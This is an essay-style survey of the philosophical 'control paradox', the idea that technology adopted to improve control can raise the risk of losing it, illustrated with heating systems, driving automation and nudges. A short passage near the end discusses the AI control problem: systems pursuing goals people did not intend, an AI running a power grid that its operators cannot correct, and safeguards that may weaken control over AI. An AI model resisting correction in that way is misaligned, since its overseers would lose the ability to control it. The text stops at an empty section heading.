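# The control paradox: how technology meant to improve control can lead to its loss

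## What it is to control something

A control paradox occurs when people adopt a technology to control something better but thereby raise the risk of losing control of it. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci named the idea in his 2020 book, *The Control Paradox*. Suggested cases come from fields including aviation, medicine, flood protection, war, politics and artificial intelligence. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand (2023) describe a similar worry about whole societies, that new technology gives people growing control over nature and themselves but also seems to have produced risks they can hardly control, such as climate change.

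Control is the capacity to keep something as one wants it, or to bring it to that state, across a range of circumstances. The person, group or institution that has or wants this capacity is the controller, and what the controller wants to control, such as a river's floods or an aircraft's pitch, is the object of control. This definition lies between two less useful ones. If control meant operating something by hand, every automatic device would take some of it away, and the paradox would be everywhere but trivial. The paradox would be hard to find if control meant only that things turn out as one wants, because a device that works would then take no control away.

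### Control and controlling

In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, a chapter about the fear of automation, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) distinguish this capacity from the activity of controlling, which consists of watching and steering. They argue that either can exist without the other.

Their example of control without controlling is the lighting in a university corridor, which comes on when somebody walks through the door. Nobody flips a switch or keeps watch, but the members of the department still control the lights because they chose the automatic system in a department meeting and could reverse the choice in another. If the university's administrators had installed the same system without giving the department any say, its members would have no control over the lights, however well the lights served them. In the first case, the members have overall control, meaning control over the whole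 practice, including the power to change or end any delegation within it.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that the department doesn't need an off switch to control the system. If a guest had reasonable grounds for disliking the system, the department could hardly say it had no control over the matter merely because there was no button on the wall. It would have to offer to raise the point at the next meeting. They admit that it is difficult to give exact criteria for when somebody has control.

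To show that someone can be controlling something without having control, the chapter describes a security guard who spends the whole night at the entrance of a bank and learns in the morning that thieves robbed it from underneath during her shift. The chapter concedes that one can argue about intuitions here. The guard may have had excellent control over who came through the front door, but she lacked control over whether thieves got into the bank. The example is persuasive partly because it shifts from the first of these to the second without saying so. A second example in the chapter is better because the effort and the missing capacity both concern the same thing, a tennis shot. Somebody who cannot play tennis won't control his shot, however hard he concentrates on the ball and on the movement of his arm.

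Actively controlling something still matters. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio borrow a contrast from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who noted that adults walk on pavements without minding their steps, while a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind in the dark thinks about what he is doing and stays ready for emergencies. The pedestrian has control over her steps without doing anything further to get it, but the mountaineer has to pay attention to have the same control. A person exercises direct control when they steer consciously from moment to moment, as the mountaineer does, and in some situations this is the only way to have control.

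Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, similarly distinguishes possessing control from exercising it, and treats both as matters of degree. The two distinctions differ slightly, because one can hardly exercise control without possessing it, whereas the tennis novice can go through all the motions of controlling.

### More and less control

In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) makes three observations about how control varies. One is that control can be more or less direct. A driver who turns the steering wheel controls the car's direction fairly directly, while a passenger who tells a willing chauffeur where to go controls it less directly. Some things we can control only indirectly. Nobody can simply will a bad mood into a good one, but a person who knows that listening to jazz or running in the forest usually helps can do that instead.

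Nyholm also observes that control can be more or less robust, meaning that it holds across a wider or a narrower range of circumstances. A skilled driver keeps control of the car in good and bad weather, tired or alert. A poorer driver may keep it only when rested and on a dry road. Nyholm takes the idea of robustness from Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, where it has an exact form. A controller has control over whether an outcome occurs if there is some order the controller can give, such that:

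- if the controller gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if the controller did not give it, the outcome would occur in none of them.

The word "order" is loose here, and turning a dial would presumably count. Himmelreich offers the definition as a sufficient condition, so there may be control that does not fit it. Still, on this definition, controlling an outcome takes more than making it more likely. The outcome has to follow what the controller does, in both directions, and in situations other than the actual one. Himmelreich sets aside how to decide which situations are relevantly similar, but that choice can change the result. The poorer driver passes the test if the similar situations are dry roads by daylight, but fails if they include ice.

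Control cannot sensibly require the ability to ensure a result in all circumstances, or nobody would control anything. Van de Poel and Sand discuss the director of a public transport company, who is responsible for transporting passengers safely. People expect her to make sure that the company hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and inspects them regularly, but not to prevent every accident that a storm or a terrorist attack might cause. On their account, such a responsibility requires the ability to ensure the result under normal circumstances, by monitoring a process that produces it and intervening where necessary.

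Nyholm's remaining observation is that control has several dimensions, and that a controller can have much of one and little of another. The paper lists five, without claiming that the list is complete:

1. whether the thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions;
2. whether one understands it, and in how much detail;
3. whether one can monitor it;
4. whether one can intervene, and how precisely, how often and how easily;
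5. whether one can change, update or stop it.

Someone who had all of these fully, across the widest range of circumstances, would have maximum control. Usually people have them only in part, and different people hold different parts. The corridor lights, for example, work as the department wants, and the department can replace them, but its members may not know how the sensor works, and presumably nobody monitors it.

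Nyholm gives no rule for combining the dimensions, so it is ambiguous to say only that a device gives people "more control" or "less control". A device may follow its owner's wishes more closely than the owner ever could by hand, while the owner understands far less of what it is doing. One way to fit the list to the idea of control as a capacity is to treat the match with one's wishes as the point of having control, and the other four dimensions as most of what makes that match more than luck. On this interpretation, a loss of understanding matters to the extent that it narrows the circumstances in which the controller could still get the result they want, though Nyholm might well give understanding more weight.

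### Setting and getting goals

A more recent proposal starts from what the controller wants. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that much of the literature on losing control of AI never says what control is. They define it as the ability to "set and get goals". A goal, for them, is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. The controller must be able to choose goals that it can plausibly attain, and must then attain them reliably. Winning the lottery without cheating is physically possible but fails the test of reliability. Goals that would come about anyway don't count either: the sun rises every morning as people would wish, and nobody controls the sunrise. (Himmelreich's second condition does similar work, since the sun would also rise if nobody gave any order.)

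Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach the goal. The entity can be a person, a company or a loose group such as a research community, and it can be part of its own system. They define a function *f*(*g*, *s*) that gives "yes" if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* can reliably attain it. An entity is in control of a goal if it has a system available for which the answer is "yes". It can therefore be in control of one goal but not another, even when one is a step towards the other. For example, a delivery company can get its parcels delivered on time even though it cannot dictate how its driver handles the truck at every bend.

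Four things have to be in place, on this account:

- The entity must be able to set goals, and to reset them when they fail or lose their point.
- The system must run a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- The system must have enough capacity to counteract whatever disturbances its surroundings produce, a requirement that Chin and colleagues take from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who named it the law of requisite variety.
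- The goals of any subordinate people or parts must fit the goals of the whole well enough.

An entity loses some control when any one of these fails. The loss can be partial and temporary, as when a truck skids on a wet road and the driver recovers. It can also be limited to one level. If the iceberg had opened only four of the *Titanic*'s watertight compartments instead of five, the crew would have lost those compartments but kept the ship afloat. Control that one party loses doesn't always pass to another. If a driver steals the parcels, he is in control instead of the company, but if he crashes, neither of them is.

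Much of this agrees with Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's account. Both treat control as an ability, and neither requires the controller to steer every part by hand. The goal-based account also defines "capacity" more exactly, because Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do. A heater may have enough power for a blizzard, but if a setting never lets it run at full power, the room will still go cold. The power the heater will actually use has to match the weather.

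The accounts differ on three points. Chin and colleagues count the choice of goals as part of control, so a patient in a coma has lost control even if every machine around the bed works perfectly. Someone whom extremist videos have slowly radicalised may also have lost some control, although he gets what he now wants. The 2014 chapter comes closest to this when it requires that the department have a say in the lighting, but it does not treat forming wishes as part of control. Chin and colleagues also describe being in control as an active state, which requires someone or something to be performing actions, while Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio hold that one may have control without doing anything. This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the system can perform the actions, as the sensor and the switch do in the corridor.

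The more important difference is that Chin and colleagues deliberately avoid speaking of control *over* something, because people ultimately care about getting food, shelter and company, and power over other things is only a means to that. This is sensible for many purposes, but in a control paradox, control is lost over the same thing that a technology was supposed to bring under better control, and without a named object there is no way to tell whether it is the same. It seems best to keep the object and adopt the newer account's focus on who wants what, and at which level.

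### What a claim about control has to name

Chin and colleagues return several times to the example of a thermostat in an office building, where someone wants to keep the temperature within two degrees of 20 °C. If that person is the building's manager, is the temperature under control?

Control depends on who the controller is. The manager controls the room's temperature because she chose the thermostat's target and can change it. A tenant who cannot reach the dial enjoys the same warm room but has no control over it, and the thermostat only maintains the target a person gave it. Control also depends on the object. A manager who controls the temperature in the room with the sensor may have little control over the temperature in the corner office, or over the fuel bill. Finally, control depends on the range of circumstances, since a heater that can heat the building through an ordinary winter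 may be too weak for a blizzard.

The period is the easiest of the four to forget. A manager who has control this winter may not have it in ten years, when the boiler is worn out and the one employee who understood the settings has retired. Control can also end in an instant. Dennett (2019) uses ballistic trajectories to show that causing something is not the same as controlling it. A gunner, for example, can decide where a shell will go until he fires it, but afterwards he can't change its course, although he is still the cause of its landing. A complete claim about the office would be that the manager can keep the third-floor rooms between 18 and 22 °C, in any weather down to −10 °C, until the boiler's next service.

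Stated this way, the claim can be false even while the rooms are comfortable. If the thermostat breaks on a mild spring day, the temperature may stay at 20 °C for weeks. The manager has lost control, but nobody has noticed because nothing has happened yet that required it. A cold room doesn't prove that he has lost control either. If the temperature falls during a blizzard that the heater was never strong enough for, he has not lost a capacity he had before. A run of good results is therefore rather weak evidence of control, particularly when the circumstances have been easy.

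Delegating, ceding and losing control are also different. To delegate control is to give the activity of controlling to another person or to a device. To cede control is to deliberately give up the capacity to control, including the power to take the activity back. To lose control is to stop having that capacity, whether or not one meant to, noticed it, or passed it on to anyone else.

Writers on the subject do not always keep to these uses. Di Nucci argues, in a book quoted by van de Poel and Sand, that to increase control "we must cede it", because software is better at controlling than people are. In that argument people hand over the activity, so "delegate" would be the safer word. Whether they keep the capacity has to be determined case by case.

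## What a control paradox is

Di Nucci's *The Control Paradox* (2020) covers a wide range of cases. The publisher's summary opens with one week in 2018, when the public learned of social media's influence on the 2016 US presidential election and a self-driving car killed somebody for the first time. The technology chapters cover drones and autonomous weapons, video assistant referees in football, self-driving cars, smartphones and medical algorithms. The last part of the book covers representative democracy, from Brexit to Donald Trump. A definition that applies to both video refereeing and representative democracy has to be fairly abstract. It also has to specify which of three different claims the term "control paradox" refers to.

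### Three claims under one name

One claim, about delegation, is that people who control something better often need to do less controlling. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio made this claim six years before the book and called it only "superficially paradoxical". A tennis player whose game has improved no longer has to look at her racket. They argue that the sensor in the corridor is likewise better at its job than people who are lazy or forget. They distinguish a stronger version of the claim, that handing over the activity may increase control, from a weaker one, that it need not reduce control. They need only the weaker version to answer people who distrust machines merely because nobody is steering them. Neither version is puzzling once one distinguishes having control over an activity from carrying it out oneself.

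According to the publisher's summary, the paradox is that people understandably fear that machines will take control, yet often introduce them to increase their own control over a task. A shorter abstract of Di Nucci's book defines the term in the same way. Innerarity's chapter *Controlling the desire for control* (2022) compares suspicion of sophisticated technology with the populist wish to recover control that voters have supposedly lost somewhere in the chain of delegation. The fear can be real whether or not anybody has lost control. For example, passengers might dread a driverless train even if it crashes less often than trains with drivers.

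The remaining claim is that the device makes people more likely to in fact lose control. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (Constantinescu, 2025) quotes Di Nucci's book making this claim about politics: "trying to gain more and better control simultaneously increases the risk of losing control". The same page of the book also says that we must cede control to increase it, which belongs with the claim about delegation, so the book evidently moves between the two claims. It also allows for successful delegation, in which a person does no direct controlling "while remaining in control", so Di Nucci can't mean that every attempt to gain control ends in losing it.

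Constantinescu's argument about AI avatars moves easily from a claim about delegation to a claim about loss of control. These avatars are digital or robotic stand-ins for a real person that a language model partly runs. One might translate its user's speech during an online lecture, or dodge a bullet before the user has time to give the command. The user delegates control of the process to get more control over the outcome, which Constantinescu calls the "proxy-control paradox". Constantinescu then argues that nobody really controls what the avatar does. This is a claim about loss, and it needs separate support. The support is largely that users cannot choose, in real time, how the model will render their words and gestures. This shows that users lose control over the process. Whether they also have less control over the outcome depends on how reliably the avatar conveys what they mean, and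 on how well they could have managed without it.

From here on, "control paradox" means the claim about risk. The claim about delegation is no longer a puzzle, and the claim about fear is mainly a matter for psychology. Someone deciding whether to install a device needs to know whether it will make a loss of control more likely.

### The definition

Call the controller *S*, the technology *T* and the object of control *X*. There is a control paradox when:

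1. *S* adopts *T* in order to improve *S*'s control over *X*;
2. *S* runs a higher risk of losing control over *X* with *T* than without it; and
3. *T* is the cause of the difference.

This is a reconstruction. The sentences that Constantinescu quotes from the book leave open who loses control, over what, and compared with what.

Let *r*(*T*) be the chance that *S* will lack control over *X* at some time in a given period if *S* adopts *T*, and let *r*(0) be that chance if *S* does not. The condition about risk is then *r*(*T*) > *r*(0).

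Suppose a caretaker adjusts the radiators in an office building by turning their handles. The manager replaces the handles with a central system that reads a sensor in every room and works the valves itself. The rooms used to stay within two degrees of the target, and now they stay within half a degree. But the handles are gone, and a fault in the central computer can shut every valve at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of being unable to heat the building at some point in the winter rises from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, so *r*(0) is 0.01 and *r*(*T*) is 0.03. The manager now has finer control of the temperature on nearly every day of the winter, but she is three times as likely to lose control altogether.

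For this to be a control paradox, the manager must have wanted better control. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio note that people may delegate for other reasons, such as market pressure to commercialise the running of the office lights. If the manager bought the system only to save the caretaker's wages, she accepted more risk in exchange for cheaper heating, which is not paradoxical. Most real purchases have several motives, so it seems reasonable to require only that better control was one of the main ones.

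**Technology** here includes devices and structures, but also procedures and institutions that people adopt to control something. The term has to be this broad for the definition to cover Di Nucci's political cases. Innerarity defends comparing machines with institutions on the ground that they have a lot in common, as do people's relations with them. One can accept the broad usage without agreeing that institutions fail in the same ways as machines.

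**The same controller.** *S* must be both the one who sought more control and the one who risks losing it. If the supplier of the heating system can lock the manager out and set the temperature from its own offices, she has lost control even though somebody still has it. If the tenants could turn the handles before and now can't, they have lost control, but this isn't a control paradox for the manager, who may have wanted them to lose it.

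A control paradox arises only when technology meant to improve control over something puts control over that same thing at risk. One of Di Nucci's chapters is titled "Smartphones from Empowerment to Surveillance". A smartphone may well give its owner more control over her diary and less control over who knows where she is, but this is not a control paradox, because the gain and the loss concern different things. It would be one if the phone put her control over the diary at risk, for example because the only copy was in an account she could be locked out of.

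Whether a technology has improved control can depend on how one describes the object of control. Suppose the central system has fewer faults than the old radiators had, but each fault affects the whole building, while a stuck radilator used to affect one room. The manager is now less likely to lose control over the temperature in any particular room, but she may be more likely to lose control over whether the building as a whole stays warm enough to work in. Both descriptions are legitimate, and people who disagree about whether the system has improved control may simply care about different ones.

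A control paradox requires only a higher risk of losing control, so the loss itself may never happen. If the computer runs without a fault for ten winters, the manager still faced that higher risk and may have been lucky. Likewise, one breakdown doesn't show that the new system is riskier than the old one, which could also break down.

The baseline is the situation without the technology, and it must include times when *S* never had control as well as times when *S* lost it. If only losses counted, every new power over nature would look like a control paradox, because people can't lose control they never had. For example, nobody can control the temperature in an unheated building. A heating system that fails one winter in ten introduces losses of control, but its owner is without control far less often than before. So *r* measures the chance that *S* is without control, whether *S* lost it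 or never had it.

**Cause.** The two risks must be for the same controller and the same object under the same conditions. If a firm installed central systems only in its draughtiest buildings, where heating fails more often whatever the equipment, comparing them with its other buildings would make the system look worse than it is. If the boiler happens to wear out in the year the manager installs the system, the system didn't cause that failure. Indirect effects do count. If the caretaker forgets how to balance the radiators because the computer has done it for years, the system has caused the loss of skill and whatever follows from it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of effect an irony of automation.

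### Must the gain and the loss have the same source?

These conditions seem too broad. Suppose the manager buys a thermostat whose sensor is broken from the first day. She wanted better control, she has less than before, and the thermostat is the reason, so the case meets all three conditions. But it is hardly a paradox, because the thermostat is simply defective and she can solve the problem by returning it.

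To exclude such cases, the feature of *T* that improves *S*'s control over *X* must also raise the risk of losing that control. The broken thermostat fails this condition because it never improves control. The central heating system meets it because one computer can move every valve, which keeps the rooms within half a degree but also means that one fault can freeze the building.

A device can also help and harm through separate features. Suppose the central system works well, but a cheap battery in its control box catches fire and wrecks the boiler. The manager gains control and then loses it, and the system causes both. But the battery played no part in the system's precision, and a better one would have prevented the fire without changing the temperature of any room. This case fails the further condition because the harm comes from a defect in an otherwise useful device.

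Defects can still play a part in a genuine control paradox. A sensor that misreads the temperature does little harm if it only feeds a display, because the caretaker can feel that the room is cold and ignore the reading. If the sensor controls the valves directly, the same error forces everyone out of the building. The faulty sensor triggers the failure, but it does this much damage only because the system can act without the caretaker, which is why the manager bought it.

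The condition is difficult to apply because it depends on what counts as a single feature. If "running on electricity" is a feature, then the battery and the valves share it. If opening a valve and closing a valve are separate features, then perhaps no device ever helps and harms through the same one. It is more practical to ask how much of the gain *S* would have to give up to remove the added risk. A better battery would not reduce precision. Putting the handles back might reduce it somewhat, since tenants would use them. Preventing the computer from ever shutting a valve completely would leave some rooms too warm on mild days.

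Understood this way, the condition is a matter of degree, and whether a device meets it can change as engineers learn more. A device that presents a control paradox today may no longer do so once somebody finds a cheap way to keep the gain without the risk. This seems acceptable, and even useful, because owners mostly want to know whether such a way exists.

The condition also excludes devices that only seem to help. Di Nucci's book has a chapter called "Control and the Empowerment Illusion", and such an illusion could leave somebody worse off if, for example, he bought a gadget that gave him confidence but no control and took greater risks because of it. Loosening the condition to cover apparent gains would again include the broken thermostat whenever its owner trusts it. It seems better to require a real gain in at least some circumstances, and to treat a false sense of control as a different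 problem that often accompanies the first. This is partly a choice about words, and somebody mainly interested in overconfidence might reasonably choose differently.

### In what sense it is a paradox

In *The Pirates of Penzance*, Frederic has reached the age of 21 after only five birthdays. Quine (1976), in *The Ways of Paradox*, begins with him because his situation sounds absurd until one learns that he was born on 29 February. For Quine, a paradox is roughly any conclusion that sounds absurd at first but has an argument to sustain it. He divides paradoxes according to how they turn out:

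- A veridical paradox has a true conclusion, and the surprise wears off once one follows the argument. Frederic's is of this kind.
- A falsidical paradox has a false conclusion and a fallacy in the argument. The comic proofs that 2 = 1 are examples, because they divide by zero without drawing attention to it.
- An antinomy reaches a contradiction by reasoning that people ordinarily trust, so that they have to revise the reasoning itself. The phrase "not true of itself" produces one. If the phrase is true of itself then it isn't, and if it isn't then it is.

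A control paradox is much more like Frederic's birthday than like an antinomy. Its surprising conclusion is that a technology can work as its designers intended, improve someone's control over a thing, and still make them more likely to lose control of it. The heating example shows that this is possible. The system narrows the range of temperatures on ordinary days and raises the chance of a day without any heating. These effects are compatible because control isn't a single quantity that the system both raises and lowers.

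Both cases are surprising for a similar reason. Quine puts the chance that a man will be more than *n* years old on his *n*th birthday at about 1 in 1,460, which is so small that people easily forget it. People who judge a heating system by its performance in an average week can likewise forget the rare week when the computer fails.

Quine also points out that Frederic's paradox is veridical if one takes it as the abstract truth that a man can be 4*n* years old on his *n*th birthday, rather than as a discovery about Frederic. Similarly, an invented example can show that a control paradox is possible, but only evidence about an actual device can show whether it raises the risk of losing control.

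Lycan (2010), in *What, exactly, is a paradox?*, thinks that Quine's kinds depend too much on what a person already believes. A valid argument shows only that one cannot accept all its premises and also deny its conclusion. It does not show which of these to give up, and two people may disagree about that because they find different claims plausible. Lycan therefore defines a paradox as a set of very plausible claims that are inconsistent with one another. To resolve it is to decide, on principled grounds, which claim to abandon. For a control paradox, the set could be:

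- *T*'s designers meant it to increase control over *X*, and it works as they intended.
- If designers mean a technology to increase control over *X*, and it works as they intended, then it doesn't raise the risk of losing control over *X*.
- *T* raises the risk of losing control over *X*.

We have to reject the general claim in the middle, that technology designed to increase control does increase it. The other two claims are consistent without it. Designers plan for certain circumstances and judge success by certain measures, such as how far the rooms stray from the target. A system can do everything they intended in those circumstances and leave its owner helpless in others. The middle claim is a decent rule of thumb, which is why its failure is surprising, but it doesn't always hold.

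Lycan quotes the philosopher Mark Sainsbury's well-known definition of a paradox as an apparently unacceptable conclusion that follows, by apparently acceptable reasoning, from apparently acceptable premises. The manager's case can be put in this form. Two premises are that her system was meant to increase control and that it works as intended, and the third is the general claim about such technologies. The conclusion is that her risk has not gone up. If we already know that her risk has tripled, the conclusion is unacceptable, and the general claim only seemed acceptable.

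According to Lycan, Sainsbury agrees that paradoxes come in degrees. On Lycan's account, a paradox is hardest to resolve when every claim in the set is very plausible and none is clearly weaker than the others. By that standard, a control paradox is mild. An engineer who has spent years investigating accidents may not find the general claim plausible, so for her there may be no paradox, but the manager's risk of a cold building is the same whether or not the situation counts as one.

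### Related ideas

Sociologists would probably class control paradoxes as unanticipated consequences of social action, a subject Robert K. Merton opened up in a 1936 article. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists the causes Merton identified, including ignorance, error, basic values, public predictions, and the "imperious immediacy" of interests, where people want an immediate result so much that they don't consider what else may follow. Several of these might explain why the manager bought her system.

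An unanticipated consequence can be welcome and can concern anything, whereas a control paradox concerns a loss of control over the thing somebody was trying to control. The loss can also be anticipated. A manager who knows about the 3-in-100 chance but buys the system anyway, because she cares more about the half-degree precision, still raises her risk of losing control.

The sociologist Helga Nowotny describes something closer to a control paradox in *In AI We Trust*. She argues that people use predictive AI to increase their control over the future, but predictions can make people act in the ways predicted, which reduces their agency over the future. Both the gain and the loss concern the future, and they may have the same source, since a forecast is of little use unless people act on it. It is harder to say whether the argument meets the condition about risk, because "the future" is too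 broad for anybody to compare their control over it with and without forecasts. A narrower object would make this easier to judge, such as a school's control over its pupils' results when teachers know which pupils a program predicts will fail.

The political theorist Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* examines a still larger idea in political thought, that technology has got out of control. This idea concerns control of technology in general by something like humanity, and it doesn't depend on anybody having adopted a particular device to control a particular thing. It is also hard to see what the baseline would be, since no modern society exists without technology. One can believe that many devices present control paradoxes and reject the larger idea, or the reverse.

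The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, is that people can easily change a technology while it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma applies regardless of why people adopted the technology, to plastic bags as much as to autopilots. It helps explain why a control paradox can last. When the manager discovers how often the computer fails, the handles are already gone and the caretaker may have another job.

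In discussions of AI, "the control problem" usually means the problem of keeping control over AI itself. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they can't effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have since developed the worry that very capable systems will pursue goals that people did not intend. A control paradox concerns control over whatever people adopted the tool to control, rather than over the tool itself. Comparing people's control over an AI with and without that AI makes no sense, because without it there would be no AI to control.

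The two problems can occur together. If a power company adopts an AI system to keep its grid stable and then can't correct the system, it may lose control of the grid as well. But Chin and colleagues allow for the possibility that people lose control only of the tool. In this example, if the company still employs engineers, it could disconnect the system and go back to relying on them.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies the term "control paradox" to AI systems. It argues that the more people try to strengthen their control over AI by technical means, the more complex the system may become, and the weaker their control. This could be a control paradox in the sense defined here. The object would be the AI's behaviour, the technology would be the added monitoring or safeguards, and the baseline would be the same AI without them. To establish the paradox, one would have to show that the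 AI is harder to control with these additions than without them. Showing that they make the system more complex is not enough, since brakes make a car more complex but also easier to control.

Under the same heading, the paper discusses two further difficulties. AI systems are connected to one another, so controlling a single point does not control the network, and people cannot adjust their control as fast as the systems change. Both make AI hard to control, but the attempt to control it does not make matters worse in either case.

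## How a control paradox differs from a trade-off

If a new heating system gives an office manager more control over the temperature but costs twice as much to run, the manager faces a trade-off. In a trade-off, a gain in control over some object *X* comes with a loss in a different good *Y*, such as money, privacy, pleasure, or control over something else. In a control paradox, technology meant to improve control over *X* leads to a loss of control over *X* itself.

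Critics of technology made much the same distinction decades before Di Nucci's book. In *Medical Nemesis*, the social critic Ivan Illich uses the example of a mile travelled by car. The traveller pays for the fuel, the car and the road. Other people put up with noise, dirt and collisions that the price leaves out, which economists call negative externalities. Illich thought cars also do another kind of harm, because faster traffic ends up consuming travellers' time and heavy traffic pushes cyclists off the road. He called this "specific counterproductivity", which occurs when using an institution takes away what it exists to provide. The price and the noise are trade-offs in the sense used here. Counterproductivity is much closer to a control paradox, although Illich was writing about what whole societies get from medicine, schools and transport, so it is hard to say whose control would be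 lost.

The historian Edward Tenner offers a simpler test in his book *Why Things Bite Back*, which Merrill (1999) reviews under the same title. Baldness from chemotherapy is only a side effect, but another, equally lethal cancer is what Tenner calls a revenge effect. A revenge effect need only cancel part of the benefit, though. If a chemotherapy cures fifty patients and gives one of them a new cancer, it has a revenge effect, but the patients still have far less cancer than they would have had without it.

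Sometimes a technology gives its users more of a good but leaves other people with less of it. Merrill repeats Tenner's figures for Philadelphia in the early 1990s, where only 3,000 of 157,000 calls from automatic security alarms over three years were genuine. Answering the false alarms took the equivalent of 58 full-time police officers, which may have encouraged crime elsewhere. The alarm owners made their own buildings safer, so they faced no control paradox. The city might have faced one if it had promoted alarms to control burglary.

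Specialists in regulation have names for these differences. Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, explains four terms from a book by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener about attempts to reduce risks to health and the environment:

- In a risk offset, the attempt partly or wholly undoes its own reduction of the risk.
- In a risk substitution, it creates a different risk.
- In a risk transfer, it imposes the same type of risk on other people.
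- In a risk transformation, it imposes a different type of risk on other people.

One policy can have several of these effects. In a chapter summarised by Esty, Graham found that American fuel-economy rules led to an offset, because more efficient cars were cheaper to run and people drove more, using up some of the fuel saved. The rules also led to a substitution, because manufacturers made smaller cars, whose occupants were more likely to be injured or killed in a crash. Graham and Wiener call all four effects "risk tradeoffs", a broader use of "tradeoff" than the one here. Only an offset affects the original target, and it resembles a control paradox only when it is larger than the original improvement.

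### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

Much the same distinction appears in political argument. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture that the economist later expanded into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), identifies three objections that opponents of reform have made again and again since the French Revolution:

- The perversity thesis is that a reform will worsen the very condition it aims to improve.
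- The futility thesis is that it will change nothing important.
- The jeopardy thesis is that it may be desirable in itself but will endanger some earlier achievement.

A critic could make any of the three arguments against the office manager's new heating system by predicting that the building will be cold more often than before (perversity), that it will be cold just as often (futility), or that sensors in every room will end the tenants' privacy (jeopardy).

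In Hirschman's terms, a control paradox is closest to perversity, and a trade-off is closest to jeopardy. He says that critics who allege perversity must show that things got worse "along the very dimension where there was supposed to be improvement". Neither match is exact. A trade-off can involve any kind of loss, whereas jeopardy concerns an earlier achievement. A reform can be perverse without doing any good, but a control paradox requires a real gain in at least some circumstances.

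One of Hirschman's economic examples could meet that requirement. To control the price of bread, a government sets a maximum. Bread sold at the official price is cheaper, but producers divert flour to other uses and some bread goes to the black market, so the average price may rise.

Hirschman adds that such effects are not certain, and he thinks people claim perversity far more often than it occurs. Seatbelts may make some drivers less careful and so cause some accidents, but he thinks total fatal accidents are quite unlikely to rise. In most such cases, he argues, "some positive margin survives". Economists often call the offsetting effect of careless driving the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety regulation. But according to Sunstein's *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), even Peltzman found that regulation was futile, which is a weaker result than perversity.

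Hirschman had come across a false claim of perversity in his own research on Colombia. A 1936 law was meant to turn tenant farmers into owners. According to most local accounts, it had the opposite effect, because landowners evicted their tenants, who became landless labourers. Hirschman studied the historical record and concluded that the law had achieved various useful things and did not deserve its reputation.

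He suspected that the argument is popular partly because it flatters the people who make it, who seem to see what everybody else has missed. He also expected perverse effects to be uncommon, because governments usually make policy in small, repeated steps and so have a good chance of noticing and correcting a measure that backfires. This reasoning applies less to devices that fail only in emergencies, because their owners may go for years without an emergency.

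Sunstein agrees that true perversity is rare and recommends testing for it. He is mainly interested in nudges, such as automatic enrolment in a pension plan, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything or changing material incentives much. The legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argue that automatic enrolment often reduces total savings, because employees stay at a default contribution of 3% when many would have chosen to save more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 equally paid employees would have joined by themselves and saved 6% of their pay, but with automatic enrolment 90 join and save 3%. Average saving across all 100 falls from 3.6% of pay to 2.7%. The policy is perverse if it was meant to make employees save more, even though it succeeded in getting more of them into the plan.

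People can also dismiss claims of perversity too quickly. In *The rhetoric of reaction, extended*, Chater and Loewenstein (2022) reply to Sunstein's criticism of their argument that nudges draw support away from larger reforms. They point out that saying a measure backfires isn't reactionary if it does backfire. Sunstein complained that they lacked good evidence, though he concedes that the ideal experiment, comparing what governments do with and without nudges, is impossible because history happens only once. A claim about a particular device is usually easier to test, since somebody else is often doing the same job without it.

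### Automated driving as a trade-off

Automated driving takes some decisions away from drivers but could make it easier for people to get around. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, consider how it affects autonomy. A 2020 European expert report lists autonomy among the principles automated vehicles should respect. Santoni de Sio and Fossa separate it into several parts, two of which belong to the individual traveller. One is deciding for oneself how to drive, such as when to overtake or how much room to leave a cyclist. The other is the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility, which depends on being able to get to work, friends or a doctor.

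The traffic psychologist John Michon distinguished three levels of control in driving. The operational level covers pressing pedals and turning the wheel, and the tactical level covers manoeuvres such as turning or overtaking. The strategic level covers the purpose of the trip, the route and the choice of vehicle. A fully automated car takes over most of the operational and tactical levels, but it could give people much more freedom at the strategic level.

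People who cannot drive because of a disability or old age have the most to gain from automated driving. Their access to road transport is often limited and expensive, which makes it harder for them to find work, get medical care or see other people. People who already drive could use the travel time for something else and live further from their jobs. Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that these benefits depend on high or full automation. With less automation, a person has to supervise the car and be ready to take over, which someone who cannot drive is unable to do and nobody can do safely while reading a book.

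Protecting people's ability to make driving decisions is a reason to favour conditional automation, in which the driver and the system share control. Many people enjoy driving and can express moral values through it, such as care for vulnerable road users. Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, calls it paradoxical that a single value, autonomy, supports both conditional and full automation. In the terms used here, however, this is a trade-off, because deciding how a car moves and being free to get about are different goods, even if both can reasonably be called autonomy.

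How much someone loses in this trade-off depends on the person. A blind passenger who has never driven has no driving decisions to give up, while an enthusiastic driver may lose something she values a great deal. The case would come closer to a control paradox if the car restricted the journeys themselves. Santoni de Sio and Fossa note that people who rely on automated vehicles may be less able to change their route at short notice, for instance to avoid certain roads for privacy. Someone who bought the car to go where she liked, by whatever road she liked, would then lose some of the same control she had hoped to gain.

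### Better control on most days, worse control in emergencies

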